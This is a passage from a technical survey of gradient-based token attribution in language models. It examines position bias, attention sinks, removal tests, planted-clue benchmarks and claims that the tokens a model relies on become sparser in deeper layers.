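Researchers handle these tokens in different ways. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes punctuation and formatting markers as "skip tokens". *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores only selected tokens of the context or question and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) rescales attention weights so that those on the user's tokens, the response and the BOS marker add up to 1. Each choice changes the total, so a sparsity study should also report how much of the score the BOS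 marker, chat markers, punctuation and words each received before any tokens were excluded.

### Position effects

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, separated the effect of position from that of wording. They slid a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that each word they analysed occupied all ten positions. At every layer, they scored the words with layer conductance, a method related to gradient times activation that averages over a path from zero embeddings to the actual input, and then averaged the scores at each position.

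In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the last two positions held roughly 30% to 40% of the total score in early layers, compared with the 20% they would hold if all positions scored equally. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer the last word held nearly all of the total, as expected from the last-layer effect. The profiles were almost identical for eight natural texts and one with its words scrambled, with correlations above 0.99. Growing concentration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is relying more narrowly on the meaningful words.

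These correlations compare averages over many words, so they don't show that position determines every score. The kind of word also mattered. Function words such as "the" had more of their score at the end of the window than content words, and content words had more at the beginning.

Some of the position effect is present before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that gradient influence in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 models is U-shaped, high at both ends of the prompt and low in the middle. The U shape remained after training. Early tokens have high influence because every later position can draw on them, so many paths through the network lead back to them. The last token has high influence because the residual stream carries its vector directly to the output.

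However, the model may really rely more on the start and end of the input. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also reports U-shaped gradient profiles, and a similar shape from blanking out tokens. The position effect is an artefact only if you interpret it as evidence that particular words mattered.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT to classify 20-token sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, and recorded which position each attribution method scored highest. An unbiased method should spread its highest scores evenly over the 20 positions. On sequences of commas and full stops, the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for BERT and 0.36 for ModernBERT with gradient times input, and 0.53 and 0.66 with the plain gradient. The bias varied with the data. For ModernBERT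 with gradient times input, it was only 0.05 when no punctuation mark appeared twice in a sequence.

Removal tests didn't detect the plain gradient's strong bias, because their results were close to zero for every method. Some of the bias may come from the classifiers, since a model trained on random labels can still learn to depend on certain positions.

### Control runs

Calculating each figure with and without the sinks takes the least compute of these controls, because it needs no further runs of the model. The controls below need new runs but can detect other artefacts.

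**A model with random weights.** *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed randomizing the model's weights, either cumulatively from layer to layer until all are random or in one layer at a time, and comparing the new scores with the original ones. If the scores barely change, you can't infer much from them about what the model learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tried this with integrated gradients on a BERT text classifier, and the scores changed quite a lot.

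A study of sparsity needs to compare the trained and random models' sparsity curves across layers as well as their token rankings, because random weights could completely reorder the tokens and leave the sparsity figure unchanged. If sparsity rises as much in the random model as in the trained one, the architecture is enough to explain the rise. But a random model can't rule out sinks that develop in training. Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to unusually large weights in a single layer, and randomizing the model would erase those weights.

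The comparison should use the same kind of score, signed or unsigned, in both models. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes earlier work in which integrated gradients failed this test with unsigned scores and passed with signed ones.

One check is to keep the prompt but differentiate the logit of an unrelated word. For "Can you stop the dog from", you could compare the scores for "barking" with those for "Tuesday". Tokens that rank high for both probably affect the model's output in general, so their scores don't explain why it chose "barking". If the target is a difference between two logits, the check needs a new pair of words, because swapping the original two only reverses the signs of the scores and leaves their absolute values unchanged.

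One check is to rank a new prompt's tokens by position alone, using the average score at each position and layer across many unrelated prompts of the same length. Each prompt's scores are divided by their total before averaging, and the new prompt's own scores are not used in the ranking. If the top 10% of tokens by position held 60% of the new prompt's score, and the top 10% by actual score held 65%, position alone would account for most of the concentration. If the top 10% by position held only 15%, the concentration would depend mainly on the particular prompt.

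## Testing the ranking by removing tokens

To find out whether the top-scored tokens matter to the prediction, you have to remove tokens and run the model again. Control runs can't show this, although they can show that a ranking mostly reflects position or the chat format.

### Removing the top tokens, then keeping only the top tokens

The usual test goes like this:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the probability of the target token.
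2. Rank the prompt's tokens by score.
3. Replace the embeddings of the top 5% with zeros, run the model again and record the probability. Repeat for 10%, 20% and so on.
4. Go back to the full prompt and do the reverse: zero everything except the top 5%, then everything except the top 10%, and so on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a random ranking and with a ranking by position alone.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, call the result of step 3 disruption and the result of step 4 recovery. Other papers call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly in step 3 and stays high in step 4.

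Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it. Liu and colleagues remove the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measure how far the target's log-probability falls each time. They average the falls at each pair of neighbouring percentages, then take the mean of those averages, weighted by the gap between the percentages. If the falls are 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, the result is (5 × 1.2 + 10 × 1.7) / 15 = 1.53.

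The fall in log-probability after removing the top-ranked tokens has to be compared with the fall after removing random ones, because removing a fifth of any prompt does some damage. With LLaMA-3.2 1B on the LAMBADA passages, the average fall was 0.26 for random tokens, which corresponds to the probability dropping to about 77% of its original value. For the tokens that gradient times input ranked highest, it was 1.28, which corresponds to a drop to about 28%. The comparison with a ranking by position matters for the same reason. If removing the last few tokens of every prompt does as much damage as removing the top-scored ones, the scores are no better than position at identifying the tokens the model relies on.

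Jantsch and colleagues subtract disruption from recovery to get a total. For a random ranking, the total should be near zero over the full range, since keeping a random 30% of the tokens is the same as removing a random 70%. On a question-answering dataset, the two areas for random tokens were 50.6 and 52.4, which gives a total of 1.8. On a dataset of short factual sentences, the random total was 8.6, so it is safer to compare a method's total with the random total than with zero.

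An area can also hide how well a ranking does when only a few tokens are kept, which matters for claims about sparsity. Arora and colleagues, who test rankings of a model's internal components, note that an area measured on a linear scale mostly reflects performance when a large share of the components is kept. In their tests, even a random order scores about 0.25, because performance rises from 0 to 1 between keeping half of the components and keeping all of them. They therefore add a measure on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Someone who claims that a model relies on 5% of its tokens should show the result at 5%, even if they also report an area.

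The result also depends on which tokens the test is allowed to remove. Zeroing the marker at the beginning of the text can remove the attention sink and damage every prediction. Removing a word just before the answer can hurt the prediction for purely grammatical reasons. Jantsch and colleagues do not zero special tokens in the factual sentences. In the other two datasets, they zero words only in the supporting paragraph or the film review.

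### Text with holes

The first objection to these tests is that the model was not trained on prompts with missing tokens. Removing tokens may lower the probability of the prediction because the prompt has become unusual, rather than because it has lost the information the prediction depended on.

Zeroing a token's embedding removes the word but leaves a working position behind. In a Llama model, normalisation leaves a vector of zeros unchanged, so the key and value that the first attention block computes from it are also zero. Other positions can still attend to it, because a zero key gives a raw attention score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight. The position therefore takes a share of the attention in that block, although its zero value adds nothing. It can also collect information from earlier tokens and pass it on in later blocks. Deleting the token avoids this, but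 it shifts every later token and puts words next to each other that were previously separated.

Removing tokens distorts the input most in the keep-only half of the test. Keeping 5% of a 100-token prompt leaves 95 positions empty, and the model is unlikely to behave normally on such an input.

One reply is that the test removes the same number of tokens for every ranking, so the gaps alone can't explain why removing tokens by one ranking hurts the model's predictions more than removing them by another. I think this is mostly right, but a gap in the middle of a name may disrupt the predictions more than a gap in place of "the", even if the model didn't need the name.

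Another reply is to replace the removed tokens with something else and check whether the conclusion still holds. Liu and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark with a padding token instead of zeros. For the LLaMA and Qwen models, their methods still outperformed the older ones. For Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, the differences between methods almost disappeared. With zeros, the average fall had ranged from 0.69 for integrated gradients to 1.67 for the best method. With padding, every method produced an average fall of 0.80 or 0.81, compared with 0.63 for random removal. So on that model, the original comparison depended heavily on what replaced the removed tokens.

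Zeros also suit gradient times input better than padding does, because its estimate assumes a replacement of zero.

A third reply is to damage the input more gently. In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed a "soft" test that scales each token's score to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of keeping that token. You draw a random set of tokens to keep, zero the others, and average the results over many draws. The test therefore uses the whole distribution of scores, not just their order. But each draw still contains zeroed tokens, and the method also introduces a new problem.

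### Comparing methods that keep different amounts of text

Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The scores add up to 1, so the soft test keeps one token on average. A second method gives the same tokens 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. It ranks the tokens in the same order, but the test now keeps 1.6 tokens on average, and the second method will probably look better because the model receives more of the prompt.

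Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this happens in practice. They measure how far the model's predicted distribution moves when the prompt is damaged. Call this distance D, and call it D₀ when the whole input is zeros. Then

sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or 0 if that is negative

If D₀ is 0.8 and the kept tokens reduce the distance to 0.2, sufficiency is 0.75. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132 in the original soft test, and gradient times input got 0.086. Random scores did better because they kept more of each review, 80 words on average compared with 19 for gradient times input.

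Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed share π. In the example, α = ½ turns the first method's scores into the second method's, which removes the unfair advantage. They repeat this for values of π from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

This objection would apply to a test that removes every token scoring above a threshold, such as 10% of the highest score, because the test would remove fewer tokens for a method that gives one token a very high score. It doesn't apply to tests like Jantsch and Liu's, which remove the same number of top tokens for every method.

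Once the amounts were equal, gradient times input beat random scores on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets. The areas were 0.504 against 0.427 for Llama and 0.467 against 0.365 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. On comprehensiveness, which is measured by removing the high-scored tokens, gradient times input beat random scores for Llama (0.878 against 0.779) but did no better than them for Mistral (0.493 against 0.499). When Huang and Chan held the attention weights at their original values, so that removing tokens couldn't redirect attention, gradient times input beat random scores in all four comparisons, though only barely in one.

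Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept, or removed, more than about half of the input. This fits poorly with sparse reliance, because if the model depended on a tenth of the words and the scores had found them, the advantage should have been clear at 10%. Huang and Chan don't know whether the tasks need more context or the methods put the wrong words at the top. The soft test is also harsh at small percentages because it can drop a high-scored word by chance, so I would want to see the same result with a fixed top 10% before giving up on sparsity.

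### Planting a clue

You can't learn the correct ranking from a removal test. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by inserting made-up tokens into a text classifier's training examples so that the inserted token determines the label. After training, they check on new examples that the classifier follows the inserted token. The correct top-ranked token is then known, and they count how often a method finds it.

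The simplest clue is a single token. In a harder version, that token affects the label only if another token is also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decides the label. Some of the most popular scoring methods did badly even with a single token. No method was best in every case, and the paper recommends repeating the test for each new combination of model and task.

This test avoids the problem of holes because the prompt stays complete when you score its tokens. It also gives stronger evidence than Yin and Neubig's grammar test, because the experimenters have checked that the model uses the clue. With a language model, you could plant an invented fact, such as a door code, in a long prompt and ask for it at the end. If changing the digits in the prompt changes the answer, the model is using them, and gradient times input should give them high scores.

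Planted clues bias a study of sparsity, though, because the experimenter has made the model rely on a single token. This favors methods that always give most of their score to a few tokens. It would be useful to also test each method on a classifier trained on a spread-out clue, such as a label that depends on which of two made-up tokens occurs more often among 40 of them. A method that still gave most of the score to three tokens would be overstating how sparse the reliance is.

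### The rival methods

Integrated gradients with many steps is the closest rival. It gives 0.5 to each token in the two-copy example, where gradient times input gives 0. Its scores also come closer to completeness, but this doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes in its input.

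AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that start with the target's value and divide it among the inputs of each operation, working back to the embeddings. Tan and colleagues explain that you can compute the result as gradient times input with modified rules in the backward pass. AttnLRP is therefore roughly gradient times input with the repairs to normalisation, attention and activation functions.

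Jantsch and colleagues' method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), is similar. It carries the target word's output vector back through a linearised copy of the network, then takes the dot product with each embedding. In each attention head, it gives half of the weight to the path that carries content and half to the paths that decide where to attend.

Ablation-based methods directly measure the effect of removing a token. Value Zeroing, for example, blanks out one token's representation at a time and records what changes. Huang and Chan timed it at 45.2 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients with 16 steps and 0.63 seconds for gradient times input. AT2, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does most of this computation in advance. It uses removal experiments to set a weight for each attention head, then scores new prompts from the weighted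 attention alone.

Value Zeroing, which removes tokens one at a time, is the theoretical upper limit for a test that removes a single token and measures the change in probability. Huang and Chan describe it as the upper limit when the test measures the change in probability, but this doesn't hold when a test removes the top 20% of tokens together, because tokens interact.

### How gradient times input compares

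Jantsch and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with integrated gradients, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets: Known 1000 (short factual sentences to complete), SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a paragraph, with answers of one or two words) and IMDb (short film reviews to classify). The table shows recovery minus disruption, where higher is better.

| Ranking | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
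|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Gradient times input does worse than integrated gradients on all three. On the factual sentences and the film reviews, it is barely distinguishable from a random ranking. Even a simple average of attention weights, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider unreliable, does better than both gradient methods.

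In SQuAD, the answer usually sits in one short span of the paragraph, and several methods find it. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that the reviews are harder because sentiment is spread over many words. If so, the methods work best where reliance is most obviously sparse, and a benchmark made up of questions like SQuAD's would favor both the methods and the claim that reliance is sparse.

Gradient times input also did poorly with other models. It scored below random on the film reviews with Llama-2-7B-Chat (−18.5 against −1.2) and on the factual sentences with Qwen3-4B (7.4 against 8.1) and Qwen2.5-32B (5.4 against 9.8). It beat random on the factual sentences with Mistral-7B (11.9 against 6.7), but integrated gradients scored 28.4. These results come from single runs, so I wouldn't rely on the smaller gaps.

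Liu and colleagues got quite different results when they tested six smaller models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families on LAMBADA and on German-to-English translation, for a total of 12 settings with 1,000 passages each. By average fall, gradient times input did better than integrated gradients in seven settings, tied in two and did worse in three. It did far better than random removal in all 12.

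Several differences could account for the conflict:

- Liu and colleagues use the norm score. If Jantsch and colleagues reduced gradient times input to a signed sum, as they do for their own method, normalisation would have distorted it in the way described earlier. They report that the sum of its scores missed the target logit by about 100% on average, which is what you would see if positive and negative scores nearly cancelled.
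- Liu and colleagues remove at most 20% of the tokens, so their test depends on the top of the ranking. The areas in the table cover a much wider range.
- Their integrated gradients may have been weak. They suspect that attention sinks distort the steps near the blank prompt.

Huang and Chan's results make the choice of model a less likely explanation. They also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and film reviews, removed words in steps of 5% and measured how often the classification flipped. The area was 0.193 for gradient times input, 0.169 for integrated gradients and 0.177 for random removal, where higher is better. The order of the two methods reversed on the same model and kind of text when the details of the test changed. Neither method seems to have a dependable lead over the other, and "gradient times input" seems too vague a label for a benchmark result unless you know the reduction.

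Liu and colleagues' main result is for their distribution-level scores, which measure how a token affects the whole prediction rather than just one word's logit. The best of these scores significantly outperformed the best established gradient method in 10 of the 12 settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won the other, translation with Gemma-3 4B. The margins between the methods were small compared with their advantage over removing random tokens. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the average fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens. The largest margin in any setting was about 0.16. Liu and colleagues also chose the best method in each group using the same passages on which they then tested the difference, and their own group had more candidates.

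Surprisingly, scores that ignore the target word do better on a test that measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues think the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on most, and that tracking the distribution finds them more reliably. But zeroing an attention sink can spoil any prediction, so a distribution-level score might also do better just by ranking sinks high. Repeating the benchmark without removing the sinks would help distinguish the two explanations.

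Tan and colleagues compared methods on 60 of their benchmark failures by counting how many top-scored tokens they had to mask before the model stopped preferring its wrong token. They also measured how concentrated the scores were.

| Method | Tokens masked | Errors removed | Share held by top 10 content tokens | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% | 0.73 |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% | 0.71 |
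| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% | 0.68 |

CP-LRP is the earlier version of these rules that holds the attention weights constant. Plain gradients were more diffuse and less accurate than either version. In the request for a trip to Japan written in Shakespearean style without commas, the gradient gave its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both versions of the rules highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

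The baseline is the plain gradient rather than gradient times input. AttnLRP is a modified gradient times input, so the comparison shows that the modified version beats the gradient alone, but not whether it beats the unmodified version. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the model only has to stop predicting its wrong token, and removing enough tokens might cause that with any ranking. A random ranking would have shown how many removals are enough.

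The last two columns show that a sparsity figure depends on the scoring method as well as the model. The models and prompts were the same in every row, yet the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.68 to 0.73. A sharper method isn't necessarily better, because squaring any set of scores would sharpen them without changing the ranking.

### Tokens that are necessary and tokens that are enough

So far, a token's importance has meant roughly one thing, with better and worse ways of estimating it. Zhao and colleagues make this hard to maintain. MIST, their method for shortening a model's written-out reasoning, starts from two separate definitions:

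necessity = log-probability of the answer with the full reasoning − the same with this token's vectors set to zero

sufficiency = log-probability of the answer with only this token's vector supplied − the same with no reasoning at all

They run the model on the question alone and replace the vector at the last position with the one from the reasoning token. So "sufficient" here describes only what one token's internal state contributes by itself, and that state may already contain information from earlier tokens.

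MIST uses gradients to estimate both quantities. At each layer, it estimates necessity as signed gradient times activation. It estimates sufficiency as the gradient at the last position of the run without reasoning, multiplied by the difference between the supplied vector and the one it replaces. It adds up each estimate over the layers, giving more weight to layers whose updates push towards the answer. It then puts the two totals on the same scale and combines them, with 60% of the weight on necessity.

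The test of the ranking is to keep between 50% and 90% of the reasoning tokens, fine-tune the model on the shortened reasoning, and measure how well it solves new problems. A competing method, GoGI, ranks tokens by the length of the gradient at a single late layer, without multiplying by the activation. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with training on the full reasoning.

| Problems and model | MIST | Gradient length |
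|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −1.3 | −9.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3 | −6.6 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 | −3.8 |

MIST did better in all four settings, and in three of them the fine-tuned model also shortened its reasoning by more. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction was 21.3% compared with 8.9%.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the gradient by the activation, because MIST also adds up layers and includes sufficiency. MIST's ablations on MATH-500 with Llama help a little. Using necessity alone lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points compared with the full method, while gradient length was about 5 points behind on average. That suggests layer-summed gradient times activation picks reasoning tokens better than gradient length does, even without sufficiency. But restricting MIST to one layer, or weighting all layers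 equally, lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.6 points, so some of the advantage comes from how it combines layers. These accuracies were also measured after fine-tuning, so they show which tokens make good training material, which is related to what the original model relied on but isn't the same thing.

MIST's choices of which tokens to keep look sensible. When it kept half of the tokens in GSM8K reasoning, it retained 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators. By comparison, 22% of the numbers remained with a ranking based on attention, and 33% with one based on how surprising each token was.

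Zhao and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, whose result matters more for this topic. They measured necessity and sufficiency with real interventions, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100 reasoning chains for MATH dataset problems. Keeping the most necessary tokens worked better than keeping random ones or ones chosen by position. Supplying the most sufficient tokens recovered much more of the answer's probability than supplying random tokens or vectors of the same length.

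But the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens by necessity and the top 30% by sufficiency shared 28% of their tokens, close to the 30% expected by chance.

If an answer requires two facts, removing either one ruins it, but neither gives the answer alone, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If either fact would do, each is sufficient, and removing one changes nothing. Reasoning contains both patterns. In a problem about buying 30 items at $4 each, you need both numbers to get $120. Once "$120" appears in the reasoning chain, a later repetition of it may be enough to produce the answer but unnecessary. In the GSM8K example that Zhao and colleagues show, necessity was highest for the amounts, including the final $120, while words about buying, spending, currency and equality scored high on sufficiency.

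One small model and 100 chains aren't enough to show that the two rankings are always unrelated. The sufficiency test also puts a vector where it would never normally occur in the model. But the distinction doesn't depend on this experiment, and it changes what you can mean by saying that a model "relies on" a token.

The claim that a model relies on only 5% of its prompt could mean three things. The first is that removing any one of the other 95% of tokens makes no difference. A prompt that states everything twice would easily pass this test, even though removing half of its tokens together might change the answer. The second is that some 5% of the tokens would be enough to produce the same answer. This could be true even if the model used far more of the prompt in the original run, because other sets of tokens may also be sufficient. The third and strongest is that the model computed its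 prediction from only that 5%. Neither kind of removal test can establish this alone.

Gradient times input estimates the necessity of one token at a time. To shorten a prompt, you need to know whether the kept tokens are sufficient as a group. Adding up their individual scores won't tell you that, whether the scores measure necessity or sufficiency. The way to find out is to remove all the other tokens together and check the answer.

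## What has been measured from shallow to deep layers

Tao and colleagues at Huawei support their claim about sparsity with two plots. The first maps the score of every position at each layer of Llama2-7B for one prompt of a little over 120 tokens. The second is a curve of sparsity from layer 4 to layer 32 on Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 instructions with answers. They count a token as important if its score is above 10% of the maximum, and redundant otherwise.

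Tao and colleagues conclude that important tokens become sparser with depth and that a token that is redundant in an early layer is still redundant in deeper ones. The curve's axis runs from 20% to 90%, but they don't list the plotted values or say how many prompts they used.

### What the formula leaves open

Tao and colleagues' score is gradient times activation. They differentiate T(x), "the output of the entire network", with respect to x, the input vector of the chosen layer, and multiply the result by x. But a backward pass has to start from a single number, and Llama 2 outputs about 32,000 logits at every position, or 4 million for a 125-token prompt. Tao and colleagues don't say which number they used. It could be the logit of the next token, the log-probability of Dolly's answer, or the sum of all the logits.

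The paper also doesn't specify whether the maximum in the 10% rule is the highest score at that layer or in the whole map. In the second case, a layer where every token has the same low score would count as completely sparse. The multiplication in the formula looks like a dot product, which would give the signed score, but the map's scale runs from 0 to 1, so the scores must have been rescaled or had their signs removed.

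Both the map and the curve include the first token. If that token is an attention sink, the curve may partly reflect how its score changes with depth. Tao and colleagues do treat the first tokens differently in their pruning system, which always keeps the first four tokens and the most recent 10%, whatever their scores.

### What causal masking could produce unaided

The target determines how much of the curve causal masking can explain. Suppose the target is the next token's logit, and an imaginary 32-layer model uses every token in a 129-token prompt equally. In each layer, the last position reads four of the other 128 positions, which no later layer reads again. The share of positions with a score of zero is then 25% after layer 8, 50% after layer 16, 74% after layer 24 and 96% after layer 31.

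Sparsity rises steadily in this model, and every position that becomes redundant stays redundant, so both of Tao and colleagues' conclusions hold even though the model used the whole prompt. The last position's score would probably also grow as it collected information, which would raise the cutoff and make the curve steeper.

The persistence in this example occurs because a position can only lose routes to the output as depth increases. If no layer after the tenth reads a position, no layer after the twentieth reads it either. The last position is an exception, since it can have a low score early on but always has the highest score at the end.

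The curve's axis ends at 90%, but with a next-token target, sparsity after the last layer would be above 99% for a prompt of 125 tokens. The final point may therefore come from just before the last layer, which would match the formula's use of the layer's input vector. Even there, though, normalisation makes the signed score close to zero at every position except the last. If Tao and colleagues used a next-token target, they probably used something other than the plain signed score.

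The log-probability of the whole answer would produce a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose 80 prompt tokens come before 48 answer tokens. The last prompt position predicts the first answer token, but the other 79 don't predict any answer token, so their gradients after the last layer are zero. Masking alone therefore makes about 62% of the positions redundant there. A dataset with longer instructions and shorter answers would look sparser after the last layer for this reason alone.

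Summing the outputs at all positions instead gives every position its own gradient after the last layer. Early positions then collect more gradient in shallow layers because more positions can read them. For example, suppose one attention layer remains, each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, and gradients pass back unchanged. In a 128-token prompt, the first position has a total gradient of 6.4 and the last has 1.0. The difference is larger when more layers remain.

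Under this target, masking makes shallow layers more uneven than deep ones, the opposite of the reported trend. The reported rise in unevenness with depth would need another explanation, such as a growing attention sink or a model that actually relies on fewer tokens in deeper layers. Masking could still make the token ranking look persistent, because late positions would tend to score low at every layer.

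If the target was the next token, masking could explain both conclusions almost entirely. If the target was a sum over all positions, the rise in sparsity is more interesting, but it describes the model's predictions throughout the text, not its reliance on the prompt for one answer.

### Persistence needs more than a sparsity curve

Tao and colleagues cite the Dolly curve as statistical support for the pattern in their map. The curve can support only the claim about sparsity, because it doesn't show which tokens are redundant at each layer.

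As the share of redundant tokens rises across layers, so does the overlap expected by chance. If 85% of tokens are redundant at a late layer, the overlap must be clearly above 85% to show persistence. Tao and colleagues report no overlap, so their evidence for the second conclusion is how the map of one prompt looks.

### When a fading score means that information has moved

Geva and colleagues published similar maps for GPT-2 and GPT-J in 2023, with a clearly stated target. They used factual prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". On average across their dataset, the subject tokens ("Beats Music") stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the network, around layer 32 of 48 in GPT-2 and layer 19 of 28 in GPT-J. The relation words ("is owned by") mattered in the first few layers and then faded, except for the last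 position, which had nearly the whole score by the end of the network.

Tao and colleagues' rule would probably classify "owned" as redundant from an early layer onward. But the model can't answer the question without knowing whether it is about the company's owner, its founder or its headquarters.

Geva and colleagues tested where this information goes by blocking attention from the last position to chosen positions across neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measuring the change in the probability of the answer. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to read the relation first and the subject later. Once it has read "owned", that word's vector can lose its score even though the model needed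 the word.

Much of the size of both peaks came from the first position, because blocking it hurts the prediction whatever word it holds. When Geva and colleagues left it readable, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The order of the two peaks stayed the same.

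Information also moves within the subject's name. GPT-2 usually kept its prediction when the last position could read only the final token of the name. When it could read only an earlier one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This fits the idea that the information the model needs moves from "Beats" to "Music".

In deep layers, the vector at the end of a name also contains facts that weren't in the prompt. Geva and colleagues decoded this vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 and found words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When they cancelled the output of ten early feed-forward blocks at such positions, the share of decoded words related to the subject fell by about 88%. A high score deep in the network therefore partly reflects what the model has added at that position, and you can't tell from a low score elsewhere which words the model started from.

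*SlimInfer* (2025) gives an example of a prompt whose correct answer is "$278". Removing the vector at the position of "278" in an early layer made the model's answer wrong, but removing it at layer 25 left the answer correct.

### Label words as collection points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, looked for the same kind of movement in prompts that teach a task by example, such as a film review followed by "Positive", another followed by "Negative", and then a new review for the model to label. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, summed the results over the heads in a layer and took the absolute value. This scores the connection between two positions, rather than a single position as gradient times activation does.

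One study tested GPT2-XL on four classification datasets, with 1,000 test examples from each. Connections from the example texts to their label words, such as "Positive" and "Negative", scored high in shallow layers, while connections from the label words to the final position dominated in deep layers. This suggests that information about the examples gathers at the label words and later moves to the final position.

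Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because when the loss depends only on the label predicted at the final position, only connections into that position can score above zero in the last layer.

In the blocking experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from reading the text before them, in either the first five layers or the last five. Blocking in the first five layers changed the model's answers considerably. Blocking in the last five had almost no effect, and isolating randomly chosen other words had almost none either. The results also held for GPT-J. This experiment is stronger evidence than the scores alone because the comparison with random words shows that the label words were important collection points.

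It also means a deep-layer map dominated by two label words doesn't show that the model ignored the reviews. Without the reviews in the prompt, the model would have had nothing to gather at the label words.

### A case without causal masking

Tao and colleagues cite *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) as a precedent for their method. It studies BERT, which has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. At each of BERT's 12 layers, Mohebbi and colleagues averaged a sentence's token vectors, leaving out the start marker, and trained a separate small classifier on the average to predict a property of the sentence, such as the tense of its main verb. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector and the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the average.

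The formula looks almost the same as Tao and colleagues', but the gradient stops at the layer under study without passing through the rest of BERT. The scores therefore can't become concentrated just because later layers have fewer chances to move information. But they show which tokens contain information that the small classifier can use, and BERT itself may not use that information.

Even so, some scores shifted towards a few tokens with depth. When the task was to estimate the sentence's length, full stops and the end-of-sentence marker contributed most in the higher layers. The share of rounded estimates that were correct fell from 91% at the first layer to 44% at the last. When the task was to detect that two clauses had been swapped, the scores of "and" and "but" rose through the layers. When two neighbouring words had been swapped, those two words stood out more clearly in the scores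 over the first few layers.

Other tasks showed less change. For verb tense, endings such as "-ed" and "-s" had high scores throughout the layers. The change with depth therefore depends on the property being predicted, even within one model. To check the classifiers, Mohebbi and colleagues retrained them on a tenth of the data. The average Pearson correlation between the new and old scores was 0.60 to 0.84, depending on the task, so the patterns were not just accidents of training. The researchers didn't calculate sparsity or the overlap between layers.

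### Recent measurements of concentration

More recent studies give figures, but most of them measure attention. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the text of a question to the tokens of a video. In Qwen3-VL 8B, 10.9% of the video tokens accounted for 80% of this attention on average. The figure was 30.6% in a hybrid model that replaces many attention layers with layers that keep a running memory. These are averages of measurements made on individual heads or groups of heads. Different heads can attend to different tokens, so a layer as a whole may draw on more of the video.

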